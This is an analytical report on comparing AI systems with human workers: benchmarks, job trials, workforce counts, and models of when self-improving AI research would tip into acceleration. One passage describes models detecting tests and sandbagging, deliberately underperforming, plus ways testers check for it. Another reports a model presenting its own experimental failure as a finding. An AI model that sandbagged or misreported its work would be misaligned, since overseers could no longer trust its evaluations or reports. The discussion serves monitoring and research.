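The Lab projected that models would reach expert level on abstract puzzles by spring 2027, but they may already have done so. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a newer test in the same series.

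### Checklists of human abilities

Another approach is to score a system on each of the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, does this for ten areas taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the most widely used classification of human mental abilities. The areas include general knowledge, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, the storage of new long-term memories, vision, hearing and speed. The paper's ten scores for GPT-5 give very different totals under different averaging rules.

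A checklist shows gaps that a pooled index can hide. GPT-5's zero for long-term memory suggests a serious handicap in any job that a person learns over months, and few of the usual benchmarks would have revealed it because each starts afresh. But the checklist gives no credit for ability above the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics in 2025, and a system that proved theorems no human could prove would score no higher. The total therefore measures only how much of the human range a machine covers, and it can't rise above 100 percent.

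Google DeepMind published a similar framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, in March 2026. It also has ten headings, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one does and doesn't know). Its main improvement is that testers would give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults and report where the machine's results fall among theirs. "Better than 70 percent of adults" is easier to interpret than 70 points out of 100, and it doesn't require the points to be equal. This measure also stops being informative once the machine beats everyone in the sample.

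### Tests on real work

The tests that come closest to measuring whether models can replace people give them jobs that somebody was paid to do. In October 2026, Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, covering graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee gets, and one attempt at each task without help.

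Graders marked the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. The researchers stress that this is a fail. Epoch would have rejected every result or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at anything that needed judgment. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style and shown many examples, Fable 5.1 put in so much information that the chart was hard to read, while Epoch's designer had drawn a simple one.

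Epoch repeated the exercise after the next round of releases. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard for an employee.

The requirements that a model still fails may be the hard ones, so a score of 65 percent doesn't mean that machines are 65 percent of the way to replacing Epoch's staff. The share of jobs that models finish could also rise suddenly. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with a probability of 65 percent, it gets all ten right about 1 time in 75. At 90 percent per requirement it succeeds 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent it succeeds 90 percent of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, but the example shows why it is risky to wait for the share of finished jobs to climb gradually. Hong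 and colleagues have already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it.

Epoch's trial covers one small employer, while the Remote Labor Index covers 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and web applications. Human judges decide whether the machine's work is at least as good as what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out in 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8 percent by July 2026. That is a rise from 6 projects to 38 in less than a year, though better software around the models accounts for an unknown part of it. The benchmark treats the professional's work as 100 percent, but a second freelancer wouldn't match the first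 every time, so the fair human score to divide by is somewhat lower.

GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and on its public version the leading models now look much stronger. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, has extended GDPval with tasks that it keeps private:

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private extension |
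|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |

All five models do worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Fable 5 has the lowest public score and the highest private one; it lost 13 points, while Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 27. The private tasks may be harder, but that alone would tend to lower all the scores by similar amounts. Some of the models may have had more practice on the public tasks or on very similar ones. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that private tests are worth buying, so an independent test-maker should check this.

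The choice of occupations also matters. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that picking fields by their share of the economy is a mistake, because frontier models will have most of their effect in a few fields. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, cybersecurity, biology and AI research, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra leads it overall but does badly at software engineering. Their selection of fields is better than GDPval's for a monitor worried about runaway progress, but it leaves out government, which is the most important field for a monitor worried about who makes decisions.

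None of these tests reproduces a whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test, APEX-Agents. They expect progress on these tests to correlate with real usefulness, but the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained. The tests don't measure the work of finding out what the task is, whom to ask and whether it is still worth doing, which takes up much of an employee's day.

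### The Riemann hypothesis and the failed job trial

In November 2026, the same month that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. The system that proved it may not have been one that Epoch could rent for a trial, and it may have had far more computing time. Still, the two results are hard to combine into one number. The ratio of machine to human success is below one on Epoch's tasks, but on the theorem its denominator is zero because no person had found a proof.

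Part of the explanation may be how easily the work can be checked. A computer can verify a formal proof, so a system can make many attempts and discard the bad ones. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, 500 independent attempts have a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one proof. A system with the same 1 percent success rate would be of little use as an employee who has to hand in one report and can't tell which of 500 drafts is good. The same ability can therefore look superhuman or useless depending on the number of attempts and whether a checker is available, so a useful measurement has to include both.

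Even within one game, how a system compares with people can depend on the difficulty setting. Mantell and Stewart describe a test on Slay the Spire, a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. GPT-6 Astra wins 98 percent of its games at the basic difficulty and 17 percent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 percent. Testing only at the basic difficulty would suggest that the system had mastered the game.

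Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, calls this combination of strengths and weaknesses "Jagged AGI". In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer, and judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He adds that the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors and made-up facts. His definition leaves out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is one task among many, so his verdict doesn't conflict with Epoch's.

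A single number can still be useful for such a system. A rise of 19 points on the ECI is good evidence that models have become much better at the sort of thing benchmarks test. But it can't show whether a machine is above or below people, because the answer differs between proving theorems and laying out a chart. A monitor needs a profile of the system's separate abilities, and needs to look at the ones that bear on a particular fear. For runaway progress, these are programming and designing experiments. The models are strong at programming, but Epoch found them bad at designing good experiments. If that weakness disappeared, it would matter more than any change in the average.

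### How capability tests fail

A monitor who takes scores at face value can overrate or underrate machines relative to people, depending on which faults the scores have.

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure progress. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch collected from mathematicians, and its hardest problems, in Tier 4, are at research level. The best score was about 5 percent when Epoch launched the tier in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated. Progress continued, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, but Tier 4 could no longer measure it. Other tests still leave room for higher scores. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use.

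Saturation makes the choice of tests decisive, because developers and sceptics can each cite only the tests that support their case. Fourteen months is also less time than many legislatures need to pass a law, so any rule that names a particular benchmark is likely to still be in force after the benchmark has stopped being useful.

Leaked questions inflate machines' scores. Models learn from enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of a test that has been online for a year. If a test has leaked, a model's score drops when the tester switches to new questions of the same difficulty. That is why the private GDPval tasks are informative, and why Epoch also had models play Slay the Spire 2, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35 percent of its games at the hardest setting, against about 95 percent for top human players. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the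 original's, so win rates in the two games aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on old strategy guides would have done much worse. Unsolved problems offer the best protection because they have no known answers to leak. Epoch now keeps a collection of them, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*.

Some tests have wrong answers or ambiguous questions. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. A wrong answer key can keep a perfect model's score below 100 percent, and the lost points then look like a limit of the model.

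Weak human baselines distort the other half of the ratio and get much less attention. People who are unpaid, unfamiliar with the tools or free to give up without losing anything will do worse than they could, which makes the machine look better by comparison. An implausible human score is one sign of a weak baseline. In the Policy Lab's data, skilled generalists score 22 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test, which is below the 25 percent expected from random guessing. The test's makers had picked questions that most non-experts got wrong, so the low score comes from the selection and is a poor measure of how people in general would do on science questions. The Lab's comparison on long agent tasks, where a human score would be most useful to a monitor, relies on only a handful of human measurements.

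Machines look worse than they are if testers make too little effort to draw out their abilities. This effort, called *elicitation*, includes giving the model good tools, clear instructions and enough time to think. If a score jumps when the tester changes these things but not the model, the earlier score was too low. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake as a researcher in Epoch's October trial. Asked to run a pilot experiment on other models, it allowed them so little text that 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about what those models could do. A careless human tester could do the same, and a regulator who relied on the result would think there was more time than there is.

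Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes the direction of the error hard to predict. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured this using 1,000 records of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use. Given one record of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, and there is no reason to think this skill has lagged behind.

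A model that detects it is being tested might perform better than it does in ordinary use, or it might deliberately perform worse than it can, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Testers can look for sandbagging by comparing results on obvious tests with results on tasks copied from ordinary use, or by training the model briefly on the tested skill and checking whether its score rises more than so little practice could explain. Neither check is conclusive, so a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability than a high score is that it has one, because the model may have failed on purpose.

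## Counting the machine workforce

A test of one AI system becomes a count of workers once a monitor knows how many copies are running, for how long, and how much of their output people can use. For any one kind of work:

human-equivalents = copies × (weekly hours ÷ 40) × speed × usable share

Speed is the number of hours of human work that one copy does in an hour. The usable share is the fraction of that work that somebody accepts. Suppose an agent takes one hour to do a job that takes a person four, and half its results are good enough. A copy that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week, so it does the work of 4.2 × 4 × 0.5, or 8.4 people. If someone has to spend an hour checking each result, checking takes 4.2 full-time people and the net gain falls by half.

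### How fast the total grows

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate the growth of AI research effort, measured in equivalent remote human researchers, by multiplying two trends.

One trend is inference efficiency, which they estimate from prices. When OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out in late 2022, it cost $20 per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By early 2025 a better-scoring model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold fall in under three years, or roughly tenfold a year. The other trend is inference compute, the computing power available for running models. They estimate that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, based on the stock of Nvidia chips and the revenues of AI companies. If developers used both gains only to run more copies of equally able models, the number of copies would grow 25-fold a year (10 × 2.5). The supply of human researchers grows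 by at most 4 percent a year.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think 25 is probably too low. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools and prompts, might triple the figure to 75. Developers can also run fewer but smarter models, and will do so where that achieves more.

The efficiency figure has weaker theoretical support, though. Effective training compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, also grows about tenfold a year, and the paper assumes that doubling it roughly halves the compute needed to run a model of fixed ability. Under a different rule for language models, derived in one of the paper's footnotes, halving the compute needed to run a model takes four times the effective training compute. By that rule, a tenfold increase cuts the compute needed per copy by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2, and the number of copies grows 8-fold a year.

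The paper describes two scenarios for the decade after machines reach parity with human researchers. In the conservative scenario, power shortages have stopped training runs from growing, and AI doesn't accelerate its own improvement. Efficiency still rises 2.5-fold a year and inference compute doubles, so AI research effort grows 5-fold a year. In the aggressive scenario, there is still plenty of room to expand when machines reach parity. Training compute doubles each year, algorithms improve 5-fold with help from AI, and inference compute grows 2.5-fold, so research effort grows 25-fold a year. Over ten years, AI research effort grows by a factor of about 10⁷ in the conservative scenario and about 10¹⁴ in the aggressive one.

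### The "600 times faster" claim

MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI research effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human research effort. The figure of 600 is AI's annual growth of 2,400 percent (a 25-fold rise) divided by human growth of 4 percent. Because growth compounds, this ratio depends on the period measured. The same two trends give a ratio of about 125 over a quarter and about 200 trillion over a decade.

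Continuous growth rates, which are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors, give the same answer for every period:

ln 25 ÷ ln 1.04 = 3.219 ÷ 0.0392 ≈ 82

Machine effort is growing about 82 times as fast as human effort. It doubles every 11 weeks, while the number of human researchers doubles every 18 years. In the conservative scenario, the factor is 41, whereas the paper's figure is 100.

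A factor of 82 is still enormous, and most of the paper's argument still holds after the correction. The exception is its claim that total research effort would grow far more rapidly than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing 2,400 percent by 100 gives 24 percent a year, six times the human rate, but dividing the continuous rate by 100 gives about 3.3 percent a year, which is slower than the growth in human researchers.

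### When the ratio would reach one

Growth alone doesn't give a date for parity, because the date also depends on where the ratio stands now. If the current ratio is *R*, and machine and human effort grow by factors of *m* and *h* a year, then:

years to parity = ln(1/R) ÷ ln(m/h)

To illustrate, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with 100,000 AI researchers at the level of human experts, against roughly ten million human researchers. That is a ratio of 0.01. With human effort growing 4 percent a year, the wait would be:

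| Starting ratio | Machine effort grows 5-fold a year | Machine effort grows 25-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 years | 0.7 years |
| 0.01 | 2.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 0.001 | 4.4 years | 2.2 years |

A tenfold error in the level shifts the estimated date of parity by a fixed amount, about nine months if growth is 25-fold a year and a year and a half if it is 5-fold. An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole wait, so it throws the date off by more when the starting ratio is lower. Anyone who assumes 25-fold growth when the true rate is 5-fold will expect parity in about half the time it really takes.

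While the ratio is very small, measuring growth matters more, and a rough count is enough. The count matters much more near parity. An agency whose figure was ten times too low could believe parity was nine months away on the day it arrived.

### Newer figures for chips and prices

Epoch has since measured one of the two trends more carefully. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while raw compute capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The 2.6 figure is almost the same as MacAskill and Moorhouse's 2.5.

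The two figures differ because running a model takes more than arithmetic. For each token a model writes, the chips have to fetch the model's weights and a record of the text so far from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. Developers also spread large models over many chips, which then have to exchange results. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch's Inference Performance Index. The index therefore rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP per second, and expresses the result in equivalents of the GB300, a recent Nvidia chip. A new chip with faster memory can count for more even if its arithmetic is no faster.

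The index still doesn't determine how many agents a chip can run, because that depends on how fast each one has to be. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from tests of Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. The system produced about 48,900 tokens a second when serving 1,536 requests at once, or 32 for each user. When serving five, it produced 161 for each user but only 804 in total. The same kind of machine could hold 1,536 slow workers or five fast ones, and the slow ones would produce 61 times as much in total. A monitor has to set a minimum speed before counting agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, does this with a measure called Agents per Megawatt. It replays the work of real coding agents and finds how many a system can run at a set speed for each megawatt of power.

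Multiplying the tenfold yearly fall in prices by the 2.6-fold growth in raw compute gives a machine workforce that grows 26-fold a year. Using the new 4.6 in place of the old 2.5 would give 46-fold, but it would count better chips twice, since they are one reason why prices fall. Using raw compute avoids most of this double counting. The 26-fold estimate is still a little high, because arithmetic itself gets cheaper by a factor of about 1.35 a year, on the paper's own figure. Allowing for that would lower the estimate by about a quarter.

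The price trend is far less certain than the chip trend. Researchers often use the price of a fixed level of performance as a stand-in for efficiency, as *The Price of Progress* (2025) does, but the result varies widely with the level they pick. Epoch AI's estimates of the price decline range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, put it at about 13-fold a year since 2023, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

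*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds much slower declines in the posted prices of 3,208 models in 2025 and 2026. Quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, a factor of 2.1. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models, which write out long working notes before they answer, used more tokens per task, and this cancelled the fall in the price per token.

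| Source of the efficiency figure | Yearly fall in cost | Growth if compute rises 2.6-fold | Years to parity from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman | 13-fold | 34-fold | 1.3 |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 10-fold | 26-fold | 1.4 |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.8 |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | 2.6-fold | 5.0 |

The last row is the most relevant to counting workers, because an employer cares about finished jobs and not tokens. It also covers the shortest period, so the price per task may not stay flat. Zhu also found that the quality adjustment is sensitive to which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those flagged for leaked questions barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the price trend by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of 1.6. Overall, 25-fold looks like a fair estimate of how fast a fixed ability is getting more plentiful, but it is probably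 too high for growth in finished work.

### A rough count for the end of 2026

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates the size of the machine workforce directly. Li and Bye started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 to 2027, because the supply of this memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can build. They converted the shipments into GB300 equivalents and multiplied by the number of agents each can run at once. They counted one continuous session of a top model, such as those behind the coding tool Claude Code, as one agent.

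Running nonstop, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. A week has 4.2 times as many hours as a working week, so that means about 33 million to 167 million agents at any moment. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The same chips could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, and match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers, roughly the world's population. Stewart (2026) describes this as the upper bound in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October.

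Hours aren't work, and nobody will devote every chip to agents. Getting from Li and Bye's hours to human-equivalents takes at least three more assumptions:

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Hours available from top models, in full-time workers (Li and Bye) | 140 million | 700 million |
| A fifth of the compute runs agents | 28 million | 140 million |
| Agents have something to do half the time | 14 million | 70 million |
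| An hour of agent time yields half as much usable work as an hour of a person's | 7 million | 35 million |

The one-fifth figure comes from Li and Bye, who use it as a conservative guess at the share of compute that earns money from inference. The two one-half figures are guesses that aren't based on any measurements.

That total covers hardware built by the end of 2027. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, chips from 2025 and 2026 make up 36 percent of the 2025–2027 total, so the count for the end of 2026 is about 2.5 million to 13 million human-equivalents. (Like the original estimate, this leaves out chips sold before 2025.) If a billion people worldwide work mainly with information, another round number, the ratio of machine to human knowledge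 work is between 0.0025 and 0.013.

From there, parity is 1.4 to 1.9 years away at 25-fold growth, 2.8 to 3.8 years at 5-fold and about 5 to 6.5 years at 2.6-fold. These figures are not forecasts, and the last step in the table could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Agents often work much faster than people, so an hour of agent time might be worth five of a person's, which would raise the ratio to between 0.025 and 0.13. But in Epoch's job trial every result had to be revised or discarded, and for work like that the usable share might be close to zero.

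The size of the whole machine workforce also limits how far the research ratio, the ratio of machine to human researchers, could jump. Ten million human researchers are 1 percent of a billion human knowledge workers, so if 1 percent of the machine workforce did research, the research ratio would equal the overall ratio. Owners could raise that 1 percent to 10 percent in a day by giving their agents different instructions, which would increase the research ratio tenfold without any new chips. The size of the whole machine workforce therefore matters to a monitor worried about runaway progress, even if most of the agents are answering emails.

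Counting tokens overstates the work machines do, though it looks like an easier way to reach a total because AI companies bill by the token. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, of 7.3 trillion tokens for agents and 1.4 trillion for humans. Most of the agents' tokens are text they are rereading. If an agent takes 100 steps, adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each step, and reads the whole record every time, it writes 100,000 tokens and reads about 5 million. An agent that took twice as many steps to do the same job would read about four times as much.

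### Copies, ability and duplicated effort

Running more copies of a model doesn't help with a task that none of them can do. The tenfold efficiency figure is based on the falling price of GPT-3.5's level of ability, and a hundred thousand copies of GPT-3.5 could not have run a research programme.

But the frontier has also been moving. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 24 points above GPT-5 from the year before. A cheap model may be able to do next year what only the best model can do today. Copies are also very useful where a computer can check the answers, as with formal proofs.

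These replies work well for growth after parity, when by assumption each copy can do nearly everything a researcher does, but less well for the approach to parity. If AI can do only a fifth of a researcher's work, an unlimited supply of free copies makes the researcher 1.25 times as productive, because the other four-fifths takes as long as before. A ratio could climb quickly on the easier tasks and then stall. Separate counts for short and long tasks would be safer, with each model counted only for tasks within its time horizon.

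Parallel workers also get in each other's way. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the number of researchers to the power 0.75, so that 100 times as many researchers speed up research about 30-fold. By the same rule, 25 times as many speed it up about 11-fold. They cite evidence that about half of this apparent loss among humans comes from a fall in average ability as a profession expands, which wouldn't affect copies of a model. But copies of one model have all learned the same things and may well try the same ideas, so they could duplicate more work than people do.

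Some research can't be done in parallel, because one experiment has to finish before the next can start. The paper includes a more pessimistic formula, credited to Phil Trammell, in which the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under this formula, ten million times as many researchers would speed up technological progress only about 13-fold, even if good ideas didn't become harder to find. However, the paper argues that mathematics, computer science and simulation depend little on slow experiments, and that abundant researchers could design far better ones. The mathematical results of 2026 support the first claim, but drug trials will still take time.

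### Will the growth last?

Critics have called it unfair to compare 25-fold annual growth for AI researchers with 4 percent for human researchers, because the comparison credits only the AI researchers with better hardware and software each year. This is true, but correcting for it has a modest effect on the timing. If better tools doubled each human researcher's output every year, the ratio would still rise from 0.01 to parity in 1.9 years at 25-fold growth, compared with 1.4 years without the doubling.

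A more serious criticism is that the two trends depend on each other. If algorithms stopped improving, investors would have less reason to pay for chips, so both growth rates could fall together. If efficiency doubled and compute grew by half each year, machine effort would triple annually, and the ratio would take over four years to rise from 0.01 to 1. Critics also point out that many technologies improve quickly and then level off, as the cost of reading a genome did. Some of them thought in 2025 that AI was already slowing, because GPT-4.5 had been expensive and only modestly better. Progress since then suggests they were wrong about the timing. It doesn't show how long the trend can last, but the trend only has to hold for another hundredfold increase to take the ratio from 0.01 to 1.

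### Capacity and use

Chips that could run a hundred million agents will do so only if there is enough work for the agents. Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the new compute served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would take in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. Even if leading developers keep up their recent fivefold growth, their revenue will reach only about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. So prices may fall sharply, or many chips may sit idle or be used for something else.

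There was little sign of idle chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found in May that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. But some compute is used to train models or run experiments, and much of the world's total is outside the top laboratories, as Epoch AI notes. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes the estimates it has published since September of how five leading developers divide their compute between research, training and inference. Figures like these could replace the flat one-fifth in the count above.

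A monitor needs to measure both use and capacity. Use shows how much the economy depends on machines now, while capacity shows how much machine labour their owners could put to work at short notice. Capacity may be more important for someone trying to act before a tipping point.

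## Where a tipping point would lie

Past a tipping point, change reinforces itself or people can no longer reverse it, and these two cases need different tests. Change is self-reinforcing if AI progress would speed up even with no new chips and no more researchers. If progress would slow down under those conditions, the tipping point is still ahead. Change is irreversible if people could not take back the work they have given to machines without greater losses than they would accept.

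Neither test depends on parity between machine and human intelligence. For comparison, a nuclear chain reaction grows once each splitting atom causes, on average, more than one other atom to split. This can happen while nearly all the fuel is intact, so an operator who watched only the share of fuel spent would get no warning.

### Bostrom's crossover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a marker for runaway improvement in *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes the speed at which an AI system improves as a fraction:

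rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the system's developers and the rest of the world. The *crossover* is the point beyond which the system contributes more to its own improvement than they do.

Crossover is the point where a narrow ratio, that of machine to human contributions to AI research, reaches 1. Passing it doesn't guarantee a runaway, because recalcitrance, the effort needed for each further improvement, can rise too. Suppose people and machines each contribute 100 units of effort, and the machines then become twice as productive. Total effort rises from 200 to 300 units, or 1.5-fold. If the next improvement of the same size requires twice as much effort as the last, it will take a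 third longer, even though machines now do two-thirds of the work.

### The software feedback loop

Forethought, the research group behind *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, modeled this race between effort and difficulty in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the day when AI can do every task in AI research, hold hardware constant, and ask whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating.

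Their toy version has one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If they instead need three papers and then 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months. If this pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would in theory fit into eight months. The tipping point is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

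The returns parameter *r* expresses the same thing for real research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. (A gain in ability counts as a doubling if it is worth as much as running twice as many copies.) Software quality then grows in proportion to cumulative research raised to the power *r*, so doubling the software means multiplying cumulative research by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled. Dividing the work by the workforce gives:

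time for the next doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the last one

Progress accelerates only if *r* is above one. If *r* is 1.2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next two take 10.7 and 9.5 months. If *r* is 0.8, those doublings take 14.3 and 17.0 months.

The formula assumes that twice as many researchers work twice as fast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) multiplies the exponent by a further parameter, *p*, to allow for duplicated effort and limited computing power. Its median assumptions make *p* about 0.3. With *r* at 1.2, the doublings then take 12, 11.6 and 11.2 months, so the loop still accelerates, but much more gently.

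Software could still improve quickly if *r* is below one. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would speed up progress by a factor of between 2 and 32, with a median of 8, before any feedback began. Forethought works through a case in which *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold within a year.

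### How large is *r*?

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional test, which compares how fast algorithms have improved with how fast research inputs have grown. If algorithms improved faster, *r* is above one.

The best data that Eth and Davidson found come from computer vision, where Epoch estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson settled on a range of about 0.5 to 2.

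Davidson and Houlden narrow this to a median of 1.2 in several steps. They start from 1.4 and double it, because more efficient training also produces more capable models. They raise the result to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. Then they cut it to 3, because compute for experiments would no longer be growing. They cut it again to 1.7, because each new scale of hardware has offered easy discoveries that a fixed scale wouldn't. Finally, they cut it to 1.2, because they guess that returns will have worsened by the time AI can automate research.

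A change in any one of these steps could move *r* across the threshold of one. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between toy experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. With 1.7, *r* comes out at about 1.0. Davidson and Houlden give *r* a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance of acceleration at about 60 percent. That percentage is the share of their range above one on a logarithmic scale, so it is no more reliable than the range itself.

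Newer estimates haven't settled the matter. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) rely on work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central values for *r* run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI. Using the average of the three, Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that each doubling would take 76 percent as long as the last, and that progress would be ten times faster after about 17 months. The calculation assumes that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas in most models of research it makes progress at most twice as fast. With a factor of exactly two and the same *r*, progress would be ten times faster after about 23 months.

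Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that a larger number of AI researchers can't always make up for lower ability, as Kasparov's win against the world illustrated. He therefore splits *r* into two parts, which measure how fast AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do and how fast the set of tasks that only people can do shrinks. A runaway needs both parts to exceed one. If AI only becomes more efficient, it eventually has to wait for people to finish their tasks, and if it only takes on more tasks, the same chips have to cover more work.

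Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for the shrinking of human-only tasks but 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the bottleneck. Both conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations. He warns against reading this figure as a probability, since it reflects the input ranges he used.

### The ratio at which progress would tip

The feedback model also yields a tipping point for the period before AI research is fully automated. Suppose machines do a share *m* of the research and the number of human researchers stays constant. When software improves by 1 percent, machine effort rises by 1 percent, so total effort rises by *m* percent. To keep progress at the same pace, effort must rise by 1/r percent. Progress therefore starts to accelerate once *m* exceeds 1/r, which is equivalent to a machine-to-human ratio in AI research above 1/(r − 1).

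Bostrom's crossover is the tipping point in this model only if *r* happens to be 2. The central estimates of *r* put it in very different places:

| Estimate | Central *r* | Machine share of AI research at the tipping point | Machine-to-human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.89 | 53% | 1.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | 1.26 | 79% | 3.8 |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 83% | 5 |
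| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 93% | 14 |
| Epoch, computer chess | 0.83 | None | None |

These are central values, and nearly all the ranges around them include 1. The calculation also assumes that machine effort can replace human effort on any task. As long as machines cannot do some tasks, the true threshold could be higher, or there might be no threshold.

### Experiments need compute

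Researchers need chips to test their ideas. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu show that a software-only explosion is possible if research labour can easily substitute for experimental compute. If it substitutes poorly, extra AI researchers mostly wait for the same chips, and an explosion would require returns to research so high that a constant number of human researchers could set one off without AI.

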